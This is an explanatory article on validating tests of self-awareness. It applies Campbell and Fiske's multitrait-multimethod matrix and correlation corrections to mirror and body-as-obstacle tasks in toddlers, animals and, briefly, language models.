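# Convergent and discriminant validity in tests of self-awareness

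## How a test of self-awareness is validated

Self-awareness is the capacity to pay attention to oneself or know things about oneself. A person shows it when she sees an ink stain in the mirror and wipes her own forehead, or when she knows that she is bad with names. Psychologists have tested toddlers and apes for it since about 1970. Tests on elephants, dogs, birds and fish followed, and in the 2020s AI researchers began to test language models, the programs behind chatbots.

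Researchers infer self-awareness from behavior because they can't observe it directly. The behavior might be a hand touching a mark, a dog stepping off a mat, or a model answering a question about itself correctly. The inference can be wrong, since a subject may pass a test without being self-aware or fail it despite being self-aware. Validation means checking whether a test's scores reflect the attribute its designers meant to measure. Psychologists developed most of the methods for this in the 1950s for questionnaires and school tests, and the same methods can be applied, with some difficulty, to mirror tests and tests of chatbots.

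### Two tasks, and what else could explain a result

The best-known test is the mark test, which tests for mirror self-recognition. The psychologist Gordon Gallup devised it for chimpanzees. *Snakes Elaphe Radiata May Acquire Awareness of Their Body Limits* describes the procedure. Gallup put the animals under light anaesthesia and painted spots on one eyebrow and the opposite ear. After waking, they touched those places no more than any other part of the body, so they apparently could not feel the paint. When they then saw themselves in a mirror, they began to touch the spots. Gallup concluded that the chimpanzees remembered what they looked like, noticed the change, and understood that the image corresponded to their own bodies.

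In the body-as-obstacle task, which needs no mirror, a subject stands on a mat and tries to hand over an object attached to it. The subject can succeed only by stepping off the mat. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, gave the task to 32 dogs. In the main control condition, they attached the object to the ground, so stepping off the mat didn't help. The dogs left the mat more often, and sooner, when the object was attached to the mat. Dogs that simply walked away from any stuck object would have left equally often in both conditions.

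The mat and mirror tasks appear to have almost nothing in common, which makes them a useful pair. *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success* recommends the mat as a complement to the mirror because an animal can pass the mat task without recognising an image or wanting to investigate a new mark. *Hooded Crows (Corvus cornix) May Be Aware of Their Own Body Size* lists three main approaches to testing animals (mirrors, an animal's own odour, and the physical properties of its body) and calls for researchers to combine as many as possible.

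Three rival explanations come up often. One is general ability, meaning whatever performance on many different cognitive tasks has in common. A toddler may pass both the mirror test and the mat test because she is good at noticing what has changed and trying something else, in which case she would do equally well on a puzzle unrelated to herself.

Motivation is another confound. The mark test detects self-recognition only in a subject that cares about the mark. The elephant paper mentions species that gather little from a purely visual apparatus, marks that fail to stand out, and animals with little interest in their own bodies. Any of these could make an animal fail even if it recognizes itself in the mirror. The mat test has a similar problem, since the subject has to want to hand over the object. Motivation can also make the results of different tests agree. *Validity of Cognitive Tests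 for Non-human Animals* warns that correlations across a battery of animal tasks can come from such confounds rather than from a shared cognitive ability. For example, an animal that is at ease with strange equipment will tend to do better on every task that uses it.

A test of self-awareness may also measure language competence. A toddler on a mat may fail because they didn't understand the request for the toy. With language models, the worry is mostly that they could pass without being self-aware. They learn from enormous quantities of text in which people talk about themselves, so a fluent, plausible answer about themselves may reflect only that learning.

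### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists call an attribute like self-awareness a construct, meaning that researchers cannot observe it directly and instead infer it from test performance. They cannot check a new test of self-awareness against a known quantity, as they could check a new bathroom scale against a known weight, so they compare it with other imperfect tests.

The simplest comparison is between scores on the same test. Reliability is how consistent those scores are when the test is repeated, or between its two halves. If toddlers who touch a mark on their nose on Monday are no more likely than other toddlers to do it on Thursday, the score is mostly noise, and its relation to other measures hardly matters.

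Convergent validity is agreement between different tests meant to measure the same construct. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability and validity as two regions of one continuum, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). Agreement between two mark tests that used differently coloured paint would mainly show reliability. The mark test and the mat test differ much more, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence of validity.

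Tests that share a label do not necessarily agree. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* reports on a large set of adult cognitive tests that mostly worked well, but even in that set, tasks labeled "attention control" measured clearly distinct differences between people.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not merely measure some other construct. Campbell and Fiske's main contribution was to insist on such evidence. Their classic example is a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated between .23 and .31 with one another, but as highly as .48 with subtests of mental alertness. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The higher correlations with mental alertness removed the modest support that the social subtests might otherwise have seemed to give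 for a distinct social intelligence. A test of self-awareness could fail in the same way, by correlating as highly with tests of other constructs as its own parts do with one another.

The remaining concept is method variance, the differences in scores that come from the form of the test and not from the construct. Campbell and Fiske described every test as a "trait-method unit", using "trait" to mean the construct. For example, some toddlers find mirrors fascinating and others find them upsetting, and this will affect their scores on any test that uses a mirror, whatever it is meant to measure.

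### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

To separate the effect of the construct on test scores from the effect of the method, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several constructs, or traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Their hypothetical example has three traits and three methods, which makes nine tests. Each correlation belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the two scores share a trait, a method, both or neither.

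| The two scores share | Campbell and Fiske's name for the group | A value from their illustration | An example with mirrors and mats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct and method | Reliability diagonal | .89 | The mark test, given twice |
| Construct only | Validity diagonal | .57 | The mark test and the body-as-obstacle task |
| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | .51 | The mark test and finding a toy visible only in a mirror |
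| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | .22 | The mark test and moving a box off a mat |

The groups form blocks in the table. A monomethod block contains the results from a single method, with reliabilities on the diagonal and a triangle of correlations between different traits beside it. A heteromethod block compares two methods, with correlations between tests of the same trait on the diagonal and a triangle of correlations between different traits on either side. In the illustration, the gap between .51 and .22 is an estimate of method variance, because both figures are correlations between traits A and B but only the first pair of tests shares a method.

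Campbell and Fiske then gave four criteria:

1. Correlations between different tests of the same trait should differ from zero and be large enough to encourage further work.
2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations of either test with tests that share neither its trait nor its method.
3. Each of them should also be higher than the correlations between tests of different traits that happen to use the same method.
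4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern in every triangle, whichever methods are involved.

Of the four criteria, the first concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a guide for students, Trochim adds that the reliabilities should be the highest numbers in the table, since a test should correlate more strongly with itself than with anything else.

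Real tests often fail to meet these demands, though they sound mild. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples comes from a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated .87, about as highly as each wheel score correlated with a repeat of the same measurement (.83 and .92). Hunger in the wheel correlated only .48 with hunger in the box. The wheel scores therefore largely reflected a rat's tendency to run in a wheel. The best data Campbell and Fiske could find were ratings of trainee clinical psychologists. For the four most valid traits, such as assertiveness and talkativeness, self-ratings and teammates' ratings of the same trait correlated between .31 and .46.

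Later matrices have failed too. In *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, different tests of the same supposed thinking style correlated .087 on average, less than scores that shared only a method (.276) and even scores that shared neither style nor method (.112). Closer to self-awareness, *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* describes a battery of this design that tested planning and self-control skills in both species. The scores shared some variance but showed no clear structure, and the small sample limits what anyone can conclude from that.

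When two tests of one construct disagree, Campbell and Fiske advise researchers to consider several possibilities, including that neither test measures the construct, that only one does, or that the construct is not a single thing. The last is plausible for self-awareness, because recognizing one's own face and knowing that one's body is heavy and in the way may be separate abilities. If they are, a low correlation between the mirror test and the mat test would be evidence against a single capacity without discrediting either test.

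Agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show convergence, but discriminant evidence is more limited. A study can show only that a test overlaps little with the alternatives the researchers measured, not that its construct is distinct from every other. For example, a mark test that is unrelated to vocabulary may still measure interest in faces.

Trochim writes that the full matrix has seen little use because it requires measuring every construct with every method and yields no single number as a result. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, call the approach widely used but concede that researchers struggle to apply it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers quantify construct validity at all, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

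### An invented example

Suppose a researcher gives four tests to a group of toddlers. Two concern the self. These are the mark test and the mat task, in which the child's own body is the obstacle. The other two use the same equipment but concern reasoning about objects. In one, the child can see a hidden toy only in the mirror and has to turn around and find it. In the other, the child has to move a heavy box off the mat to free the toy. The numbers below are invented. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between two tests of the same construct are in bold.

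*A matrix that passes (invented)*

| | Mark test | Toy in mirror | Own body on mat | Box on mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark test (self, mirror) | (.60) | | | |
| Toy in mirror (objects, mirror) | .25 | (.70) | | |
| Own body on mat (self, mat) | **.45** | .15 | (.50) | |
| Box on mat (objects, mat) | .10 | **.30** | .20 | (.65) |

The two self-awareness tests, the mark test and the body task, correlate at .45, which is respectable compared with those ratings of trainee psychologists. The mark test correlates less with the other mirror test, the toy in the mirror (.25), and hardly at all with the box on the mat (.10). The body task follows the same pattern, correlating at .20 with the box and .15 with the toy. Something other than shared equipment or skill with objects therefore links the two self-awareness tests.

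*A matrix that fails (invented)*

| | Mark test | Toy in mirror | Own body on mat | Box on mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark test (self, mirror) | (.60) | | | |
| Toy in mirror (objects, mirror) | .49 | (.70) | | |
| Own body on mat (self, mat) | **.45** | .46 | (.50) | |
| Box on mat (objects, mat) | .42 | **.44** | .48 | (.65) |

The .45 correlation is unchanged here, so a paper that reported only that figure would read the same in both cases. But the body task now correlates just as strongly (.46) with finding a toy in a mirror, a test that shares neither its construct nor its equipment. All the tasks correlate with one another, and the simplest explanation is that some toddlers are better at tests. The researcher needed the two object tasks to discover this.

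Two cautions apply even to the good matrix. Testing Campbell and Fiske's requirement of a constant pattern takes at least three constructs, because with two, each triangle contains only one correlation. Small samples also make the correlations very imprecise. With 50 toddlers, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .45 runs from about .20 to .65, which includes most of the comparison values in either table.

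### Removing general ability and allowing for noise

If a researcher has measured general ability separately, arithmetic can estimate how much of the agreement between two tests it accounts for. The partial correlation between tests $x$ and $y$, holding a third variable $z$ constant, is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the mark test and the body task correlate at .45, and each correlates at .65 with general ability. Ability alone would then produce a correlation of .65 × .65 = .4225 between them. Controlling for ability leaves a partial correlation of (.45 − .4225) / (1 − .4225) = .0275 / .5775, or about .05, so almost none of the apparent convergence remains.

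The formula controls for ability only as well as the test measures it. If the test of general ability has a reliability of .70, the two correlations of .65 fall to about .54 in the data, and the partial correlation is .22. Most of that .22 comes from ability that controlling for the noisy test score did not remove, though it could be mistaken for a trace of self-awareness.

Controlling for general ability can also remove too much. If taking oneself as an object of thought partly consists of general abilities, such as holding two representations in mind at once, then holding ability constant removes part of the construct along with the confound. Researchers can't settle this with a formula because it depends on what they mean by self-awareness, and it is better to state that definition before seeing the results.

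A factor common to all the tests in a battery is hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, with verbal and pictorial questions, in which a general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the systematic variance. They thought the factor could reflect real competence in both subjects, but could equally reflect the multiple-choice format or differences in conscientiousness and in motivation to do well on tests. They called it uninterpretable without more varied methods and more independent traits. For a battery of self-awareness tests, the same advice means measuring motivation as well as ability.

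Noise has its own formula. Unreliable tests cannot correlate highly even when the underlying attributes are identical, and the correction for unreliability estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of .60 and .50, as in the invented tables, the bottom of the fraction is √.30, or about .55. That is the highest correlation the two tests can be expected to show, so a .45 between them is close to the ceiling, and it corrects to .82.

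An unreliable test can appear to have discriminant validity because it is too noisy to correlate with anything, including general ability. A claim that a test measures something distinct from ability therefore needs to include an estimate of the test's reliability. This estimate is hard to obtain for the mark test, because a child or an ape that has once used a mirror to find a mark may have learned something by the second session.

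Pass/fail scoring, which is usual for mirror and mat tests, further limits how high the correlation between two tests can be. If 80% of a group pass one test and 40% pass the other, the correlation can't exceed .41, even if every child who passes the harder test also passes the easier one. In such cases, a table showing which children passed which tests is more informative than the correlation coefficient.

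### Latent-variable models

Later statisticians folded these corrections into a single model. A latent variable is a quantity that appears in the model but not in the data, and that accounts for correlations among the things researchers did measure. In the version closest to the 1959 matrix, each score is a weighted sum of a trait factor, a method factor and error:

$$\text{score}=\lambda\,T+\gamma\,M+e$$

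The mark test would depend on a self-awareness factor $T$ and a mirror factor $M$, and the weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ would show how much it depends on each. The model is hard to fit. According to Marsh and colleagues, the software often fails to find a solution, or returns impossible ones with negative variances, even on simulated data built to suit the model. Simplified versions have fewer of these problems but restrict the form method effects can take, and specialists disagree about which version to use.

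Marsh and colleagues' own proposal is more modest. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items and fit an ordinary measurement model, which gives a matrix of correlations already corrected for measurement error. Then they apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to it with standard errors, so that "higher than" becomes a statistical test. (They count five guidelines, having split off one about average levels of correlation from the requirement of a constant pattern.)

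Their demonstration uses data from 18,047 eighth-graders in four countries, with five constructs measured in each of five school subjects. One construct is self-concept, which here means a student's opinion of her own ability in a subject, not self-awareness. Self-concept in mathematics correlated more strongly with self-concept in physics (.51) than with extrinsic motivation in mathematics (.35) or physics (.20). Across the whole matrix, the average correlation for the same construct in different subjects was .43. This was .28 higher than the average for pairs that shared neither construct nor subject, but only .04 higher than the average for different constructs in the same subject.

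In this framework, method and trait are also interchangeable. A researcher interested in school subjects could read the same table with the subjects as traits and the constructs as methods, and the more the comparison favors the constructs, the less it favors the subjects. Similarly, a researcher measuring self-awareness would want to exclude the effect of skill at using reflections, while one studying how animals use mirrors as tools would want to measure that skill.

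The requirements will be hard to meet in self-awareness research. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three items per factor and more than 200 subjects. A mark test typically yields a single pass or failure per subject, and no laboratory has 200 chimpanzees. A language model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, but few models count as separate subjects.

### Individuals, species and models

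The meaning of a correlation between two tests depends on the units compared, which vary from study to study in this field. A correlation across toddlers shows whether children who pass the mirror test also tend to pass the mat test, so it concerns differences among individuals of one species. A correlation across species shows whether the kinds of animal that pass one test also tend to pass the other, which bears on which capacities evolved together. A correlation across AI models concerns what training produces together.

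Two tests can correlate across a mixed sample even when they are unrelated within each group. For example, 80% of one species and 20% of another might pass the mark test, with the same rates on the mat test. Even if passing one test has no bearing on passing the other within each species, a sample with equal numbers of both would show a correlation of .36, due entirely to the difference between the species. Similarly, in a sample of toddlers aged 12 to 24 months, any two abilities that improve with age will correlate. Language models differ so widely in general ability that two unrelated benchmarks can correlate for this reason alone. Campbell and Fiske warned of the reverse problem, that a sample with too narrow a range on some trait lowers every correlation involving it.

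Species and models are related to one another, which creates a further difficulty that largely doesn't arise with toddlers. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, share an ancestor from perhaps two million years ago. If both pass a test, they may have inherited the capacity from that ancestor, in which case the two passes reflect a single evolutionary event. Biologists account for this by including the family tree in their statistics, so that a resemblance between close relatives counts for less than one between distant relatives.

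AI models come in families, so their scores are not independent. A company releases several sizes and versions of a model, trained on much the same text, and other developers adapt those or train new models on their output. Suppose 40 models fall into four families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at .8. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 40 count as 40 / (1 + 9 × .8), or about five independent models, for estimating an average. Correlations between tests are affected in much the same way, so a scatter plot of 40 models can contain very little independent evidence. Developers rarely publish everything about how a model was derived, so nobody can reconstruct the relationships between models with much confidence. Analysing each family as a single unit is cruder than modelling those relationships, but safer.

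### Whether correlations can establish validity at all

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues against validating a test by its correlations with other tests. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. The paper concludes that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes.

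Under this definition, the mark test is valid if differences in self-recognition cause differences in who touches the mark. A correlation of .45 with the mat test cannot show this, as the failing matrix shows, and the mark test can be valid without such a correlation. Nearly all healthy adults recognise themselves in a mirror, so among them the test would yield no differences and correlate with nothing, even though recognition would still cause touching.

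One reply is that Campbell and Fiske were already thinking causally. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* interprets them as holding that both the attribute and the measuring procedure cause the scores, and that the comparisons in the matrix are a strategy for telling the two influences apart. On this reading, the correlations are evidence about causes, and validity need not consist in them.

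In *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, Stone (2022) separates the validity of a measure relative to a construct from the legitimacy of the construct itself. Whether a unified self-awareness exists would then be a separate question from whether the mark test measures it. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* goes further and treats validating a construct as evaluating a scientific theory, which it distinguishes from validating a test.

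The causal definition seems right as an account of what people want from a test, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop looking at correlations. If a test of self-awareness agrees with tests of object reasoning as well as it agrees with other tests of self-awareness, the claim that it isolates a causal contribution from self-awareness loses much of its support. Favorable correlations support that claim less strongly than unfavorable ones count against it. Experimental controls come closer to what Borsboom and colleagues ask for. Gallup checked that chimpanzees ignored the paint until they had a mirror, and Lenkei and colleagues used an object fixed to the ground. Each control changes one link in the supposed causal chain and leaves the rest alone.

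Researchers disagree about whether the causal claim explains the behaviour of individuals or only the differences between them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, that the standard models support a causal reading only of differences between people. To reach conclusions about an individual, a researcher has to model processes inside that individual. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within the subject, and Borsboom (2015) replied in a comment, *What is causal about individual differences?* The dispute matters for mirror studies because their usual headline is that a particular chimpanzee recognised itself. A control condition run on the same chimpanzee provides direct evidence about that claim, while a matrix computed over fifty chimpanzees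 is relevant only if whatever makes them differ from one another is also at work inside each of them.

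## Toddlers at the mirror and on the mat

Toddlers start to pass both the mark test and the body-as-obstacle task at around 18 months, so they are natural subjects for comparing the two. If both tests measure self-awareness, children who touch the mark should be more likely to step off the mat.

The mat task goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched his 18-month-old daughter try to pick up a rag she was standing on. She apparently did not understand that her own weight was holding it down, though she soon learned to step off. *Cultural differences in self-recognition* (Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2017) cites two later experiments, from 1983 and 1990, in which infants also tended to pass at around 18 months. A toddler who keeps shifting about on a plain mat will sooner or later step off it by accident. *The development of body self-awareness* (Moore, Mealiea and colleagues,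 2007) describes a new apparatus built to rule out this trial and error.

### The cart and the heavy object

Moore and colleagues tied a mat to the axle of a toy shopping cart, put a child on the mat, and encouraged the child to push the cart to their mother. The cart wouldn't roll while the child's weight was on the mat, so the child had to get off and move the cart from the side or the front. In a second version, the researchers put a heavy object on the mat instead of the child.

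Ross and colleagues report that significantly more 21-month-olds than 15-month-olds understood that they had to step off. Age made no difference in the version with the heavy object. Only the self version correlated with mirror self-recognition. Ross and colleagues call this "only a moderate correlation", and Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, call it "relatively low".

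The object version is a discriminant check of the kind Campbell and Fiske wanted. Both versions use the same cart and mat, and in both the child has to understand the request, want to comply, and work out that something on the mat is holding the cart back. A toddler who is simply clever, obliging or good with language should therefore do well on both. If the mark test correlated equally with the two versions, that would suggest it measures some of this general competence. Moore and colleagues found that it correlated only with the version in which the child's own body was the obstacle.

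How much this proves depends partly on how hard the object version is. Enough children have to fail it, because a task that nearly everyone passes can't correlate strongly with anything. The two correlations also need to be compared directly, because with the sample sizes usual in this field, one can be significant and the other not even when they barely differ. And the versions differ in more than whether the child's own body is involved. A child can see the whole of a heavy object on a mat, but to see herself on it she has to look down, away from the cart and her mother.

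Age could also produce this pattern in a sample of mixed ages, because between 15 and 21 months children improve at mirror self-recognition and the self version of the cart task, but not at the object version. Vanhooland and colleagues describe the children who took both tests as 18-month-olds. If they were all close to that age, age can't explain much of the correlation.

Celia Brownell, Stephanie Zerwas and Geetha Ramani ran a similar check in *"So Big"* (2007), a study of toddlers between 17 and 30 months. They compared obstacle tasks about the child's body with versions that were not about the self. Ross and colleagues report that the two did not correlate, which is evidence against a large effect of shared equipment or instructions. This evidence would be weaker if the body tasks measured only noise. However, children's scores on the study's three body-size tasks did correlate with one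 another, so at least some of its measures picked up real differences between children.

### Zambia, Scotland and Turkey

Ross and colleagues gave both self-awareness tests to 86 infants in three countries: 33 from rural Ikelenge in Zambia, 31 from Dundee in Scotland and 22 from Istanbul in Turkey. The infants were 15 to 18 months old and could walk unsupported. The researchers did not run the version with the heavy object.

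Each infant first played in front of a mirror and then with the cart, because some had little experience of either. For the cart test, the researcher put the infant on the mat attached to the cart and encouraged them to push the cart to their mother, about two metres away. Infants passed if they stepped off the mat without help and moved the cart, and the test ended after five failed pushes. Later, during free play, the mother discreetly put a sticker on the infant's forehead. No infant reached for the sticker before the mirror came out. Infants passed the mark test if they touched within 2 cm of the sticker while in front of the mirror.

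The researchers expected culture to affect performance. In their account, urban Scottish parents encourage a child to see herself as a separate individual, which suits a test about one's own appearance. Rural Zambian parents put more weight on relations with others, which may suit a test that involves bringing something to somebody. The researchers expected the Turkish infants to fall in between or show a mixture.

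The results roughly fit. Scottish infants did best at the mirror and worst with the cart, while Zambian infants did worst at the mirror and outperformed the Scottish infants with the cart. The rankings were not exact opposites, because the Turkish infants did about as well as the Scottish infants at the mirror (p = 1.00) and about as well as the Zambian infants with the cart (p = .77).

Among the 74 infants with a result on both tests, passing one was unrelated to passing the other. The correlation was .006 (phi, the ordinary correlation applied to two pass/fail scores), with a 95% confidence interval from about −.22 to .23, so these data are hard to reconcile with even a moderate correlation.

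Ross and colleagues computed the association between the two tests separately for each country and found nothing significant, with phi at .22 in Zambia, .17 in Turkey and .18 in Scotland. These figures have no sign, so any of them could be negative. If all three were positive, they could cancel out in the pooled figure only if the countries ranked in opposite directions on the two tests and differed enough. Country differences of the size Ross and colleagues found could lower the pooled correlation by at most about .08, which is too little to bring three correlations of around .2 down to zero. So in at least one country, the infants who passed one test were probably somewhat less likely to pass the other, which is about what chance would produce with 21 to 29 infants per country.

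The null result warrants caution for several reasons. Nine of the eleven infants who refused to approach the cart were Zambian, which removed more than a quarter of the Zambian sample from the cart results. None of the Zambian infants had played with such a cart, whereas about half of the others had played with something similar. If the infants who refused were warier, and warier infants are also more likely to stand in place and push, the remaining Zambian infants would perform better than the full group would have. The Zambian families were also the only ones whose researcher came from another country, although a local guide helped.

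The age range is the other obvious problem. Ross and colleagues chose 15 to 18 months to catch early passes, which was sensible for comparing countries. It is less suitable for a correlation, because many infants of that age have yet to develop either ability, and the sample has the narrow range that Campbell and Fiske warned about. Moore and colleagues found an age difference on the cart between 15 and 21 months, and the Ross sample covers only half of that span.

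The cart was also harder to score than the mirror. When a second coder scored the first fifth of the sample, agreement corrected for chance was .87 for the mirror and only .57 for the cart. The coders disagreed about infants who shoved hard and let a foot slip off the mat, which frees the cart without showing insight. They agreed to count these as failures, which presumably made the final scores more consistent than .57 suggests. Even so, noise alone can't explain the weak correlation between the tests. With the reliabilities in the invented tables, a perfect underlying correlation would appear as about .55, far outside the confidence interval. The highest underlying correlation compatible with the data would be a little over .4.

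The evidence for the cultural explanation is weaker than the evidence for the country differences. Ross and colleagues filmed each mother and infant playing with stacking cups and coded 90 seconds of the play. Infants whose mothers talked more were more likely to pass the mirror test (a correlation of .25) and less likely to pass the cart test (−.27). But Scottish mothers uttered about 32 phrases in that time and Zambian mothers about 8, so these correlations may largely reflect the difference between the countries. When the researchers put country and parenting into one statistical model, no parenting measure independently predicted either test result, but country still did.

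Ross and colleagues also considered more mundane explanations. One is experience with mirrors, since over 90% of the Scottish and Turkish infants regularly played with them, compared with 15% of the Zambian infants. But they cite a 1986 study in which Bedouin infants without mirrors passed the mark test at the same age as other infants in Israel. Zambian infants also tended to walk earlier, which might have given them more practice with their bodies getting in the way, but early walkers in the sample did no better with the cart. Some children may also recognize themselves and see no reason to touch the mark.

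### One poor test, or several kinds of self-awareness

If the true correlation between the mirror and cart tests is low, Campbell and Fiske's possible explanations reduce to two. Either at least one of the tests is poor, or both tests work and self-awareness has several parts that develop at about the same time without depending much on each other.

Moore and colleagues favored the second reading, even though they found a moderate correlation. They suggested that the mirror tests whether a child knows she has a particular appearance, while the cart tests whether she knows that her body is a physical object whose weight affects things around it. Lenkei and colleagues took a similar view after working with dogs, describing self-representation as an array of more or less connected skills. But they also report Moore's argument that the tests should be related because both depend on understanding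 how one's own movements relate to movements in the environment.

Both readings predict the same low correlation between the mirror and cart tests, but they make different predictions about other tests. A poor test should correlate with nothing, including close variants of itself. If self-awareness has parts, each test should correlate much more with other tests of the same part than with tests of other parts. A researcher therefore needs to give the same children at least two tests of each part and measure how consistent each test is.

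Brownell, Nichols and colleagues (2010) came fairly close to this design in *The Head Bone's Connected to the Neck Bone*, but left out the cart. They tested 61 toddlers, about half aged 20 months and half aged 30 months. To measure awareness of body size, they counted how often a child seriously tried to put on doll clothes, squeeze through a doorway 10 cm wide, or sit on a doll's chair. To measure knowledge of the body's layout, they asked children to copy an adult by putting a sticker on the same body part, which the adult never named, and by placing a closed fist on the same spot, such as the chin or the stomach. They also gave the mark test and asked parents about the child's self-understanding and use of pronouns. They combined the mark test and the two parent measures into a single score for "reflective self-awareness".

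| Measures compared | What Brownell and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Mark test, parents' ratings of self-understanding, and pronouns | Correlations of .35 to .59 with one another |
| Doll clothes, doorway and toy chair | Correlations of .22 to .35 with one another |
| Stickers and fist gestures | .32, holding age and general imitation constant |
| Body size and body layout | No significant correlation, with or without age held constant |
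| Reflective self-awareness and body-size errors | −.33, but weaker than .20 with age held constant |
| Reflective self-awareness and body layout | .38, but below .20 with age held constant |

These results seem to largely fit the second reading. Tests of the same part correlate at least modestly, and tests of different parts mostly don't once age is held constant. Poor measurement of body size or body layout can't easily explain the gap between them, because the tasks within each set correlate with one another.

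The study also has a control similar to the heavy object. Before comparing stickers with gestures, Brownell and colleagues had the children imitate three tabletop actions, such as sliding a block. These require the same willingness to copy an adult and similar control of the hand, but they are not about the child's body. Children who were good with the stickers were also better at the tabletop actions, so some of the agreement between stickers and gestures might have come from general skill or interest in imitation. The correlation between stickers and gestures was .43 with tabletop imitation held constant, and .32 with age held constant as well. The younger children imitated the tabletop actions as well as the older ones and did worse only when they had to place the gesture on themselves.

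Age may have a larger effect on the last two rows of the table than it appears. Age group accounted for 51% of the variance in reflective self-awareness, equivalent to a correlation of about .71. A body task that correlated at .45 with age would therefore correlate at about .32 with reflective self-awareness (.71 × .45), even if nothing else connected them. Brownell and colleagues observed a correlation close to this.

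The remaining link may not be zero. By 30 months, 81% of the children passed the mark test outright and none clearly failed, so the results varied too little for a correlation to show up easily. Controlling for age, like controlling for general ability, may also remove some of the construct itself.

For the mirror and the cart, the choice between the readings is still open. Similar tests agree with the mirror test. The evidence for the cart depends more heavily on Moore and colleagues' object version and the moderate correlation they found, and Ross and colleagues found no correlation. Robinson (2013) also found none in a student thesis at the University of Chester, but a sample of 12 infants is too small to rule out much. A conventional study would settle the question by giving the same toddlers the mark test, a second test of recognizing one's appearance, the cart, a plain blanket version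 of the same problem, and the heavy object, and repeating some of the tests. If the cart agreed with the blanket but not with the mirror, self-awareness would probably have parts. If the cart didn't agree even with the blanket, the problem would be the cart test itself.

Mirror researchers have a matching control, a test of whether a child can use a reflection to find an object. Ross and colleagues cite two studies in which children acquired this skill sometimes before and sometimes after they passed the mark test, which is evidence that recognizing oneself isn't just a matter of understanding mirrors. But Edison notes in *The Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy* that earlier researchers treated finding a reflected object as one component of self-knowledge, alongside touching the mark, recognizing one's photo, and using one's name or pronouns. A correlation between the two tasks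 would support the mark test's convergent validity for researchers who take this view, but would count against its discriminant validity for those who use the object task as a control.

### Language and general development

The heavy object controls for a child's understanding of what the adult wants. The mark test has no such control for language, which can affect the score directly. *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* counted a child as recognizing herself if she touched the mark, used a first-person pronoun or said her own name. Brownell and colleagues also accepted the child's name as a pass. This inflates the correlation between the mark test and pronoun use, since a toddler can score on both by talking. *Fronto-temporoparietal connectivity and self-awareness in 18-month-olds* (Bulgarelli, Blasi and colleagues, 2019) was stricter and classified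 toddlers who said their name without touching their face as ambiguous.

Even when only touching counts as a pass, children who develop faster in general may pass earlier. Most researchers deal with this by holding age constant or by testing children of nearly the same age. Bulgarelli and colleagues tested 43 toddlers of nearly the same age and found stronger connectivity between frontal and temporoparietal brain regions in those who recognized themselves. These regions overlap with a network that is active when adults think about themselves, and the researchers argued that motivation or knowledge of mirrors would be unlikely to explain the link between connectivity and self-recognition. They also cite earlier work in which, after controlling for age, mirror self-recognition was related to empathy and to the maturity of one of these regions.

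Two toddlers born on the same day can be months apart in mental age, the level of development at which they perform on a range of tests. A faster-developing toddler might have a more mature brain, more empathy and a better chance of passing the mirror test, with no special connection between the three. To rule this out, researchers need to measure verbal ability or mental age as well as age in months.

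In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues (2015) followed 89 children in Munich from 9 months to age 4. They gave the mark test at 24 months, and 68% passed. Among the 54 children who had both scores, the mark test's correlation with verbal IQ was −.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −.30 to .24. On its face, this is good discriminant evidence, since a test that depended heavily on verbal ability should correlate more strongly with verbal IQ.

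The trouble is the timing. The children took the IQ test at age 4, more than two years after the mirror. It consisted of two subtests, one of general knowledge and one of verbal reasoning, and it compared each child with others of the same age. The result therefore makes it unlikely that the mirror test picks out children who will be verbally able at 4, but it leaves open whether the children who passed at 24 months had larger vocabularies at 24 months. There is a small hint that they might have. Girls passed far more often than boys, 85% against 51%, and girls of that age tend to be ahead in vocabulary, while by age 4 the boys and girls in this sample had similar verbal IQs. (Brownell and colleagues found no sex difference on the mark test, so the hint is weak.)

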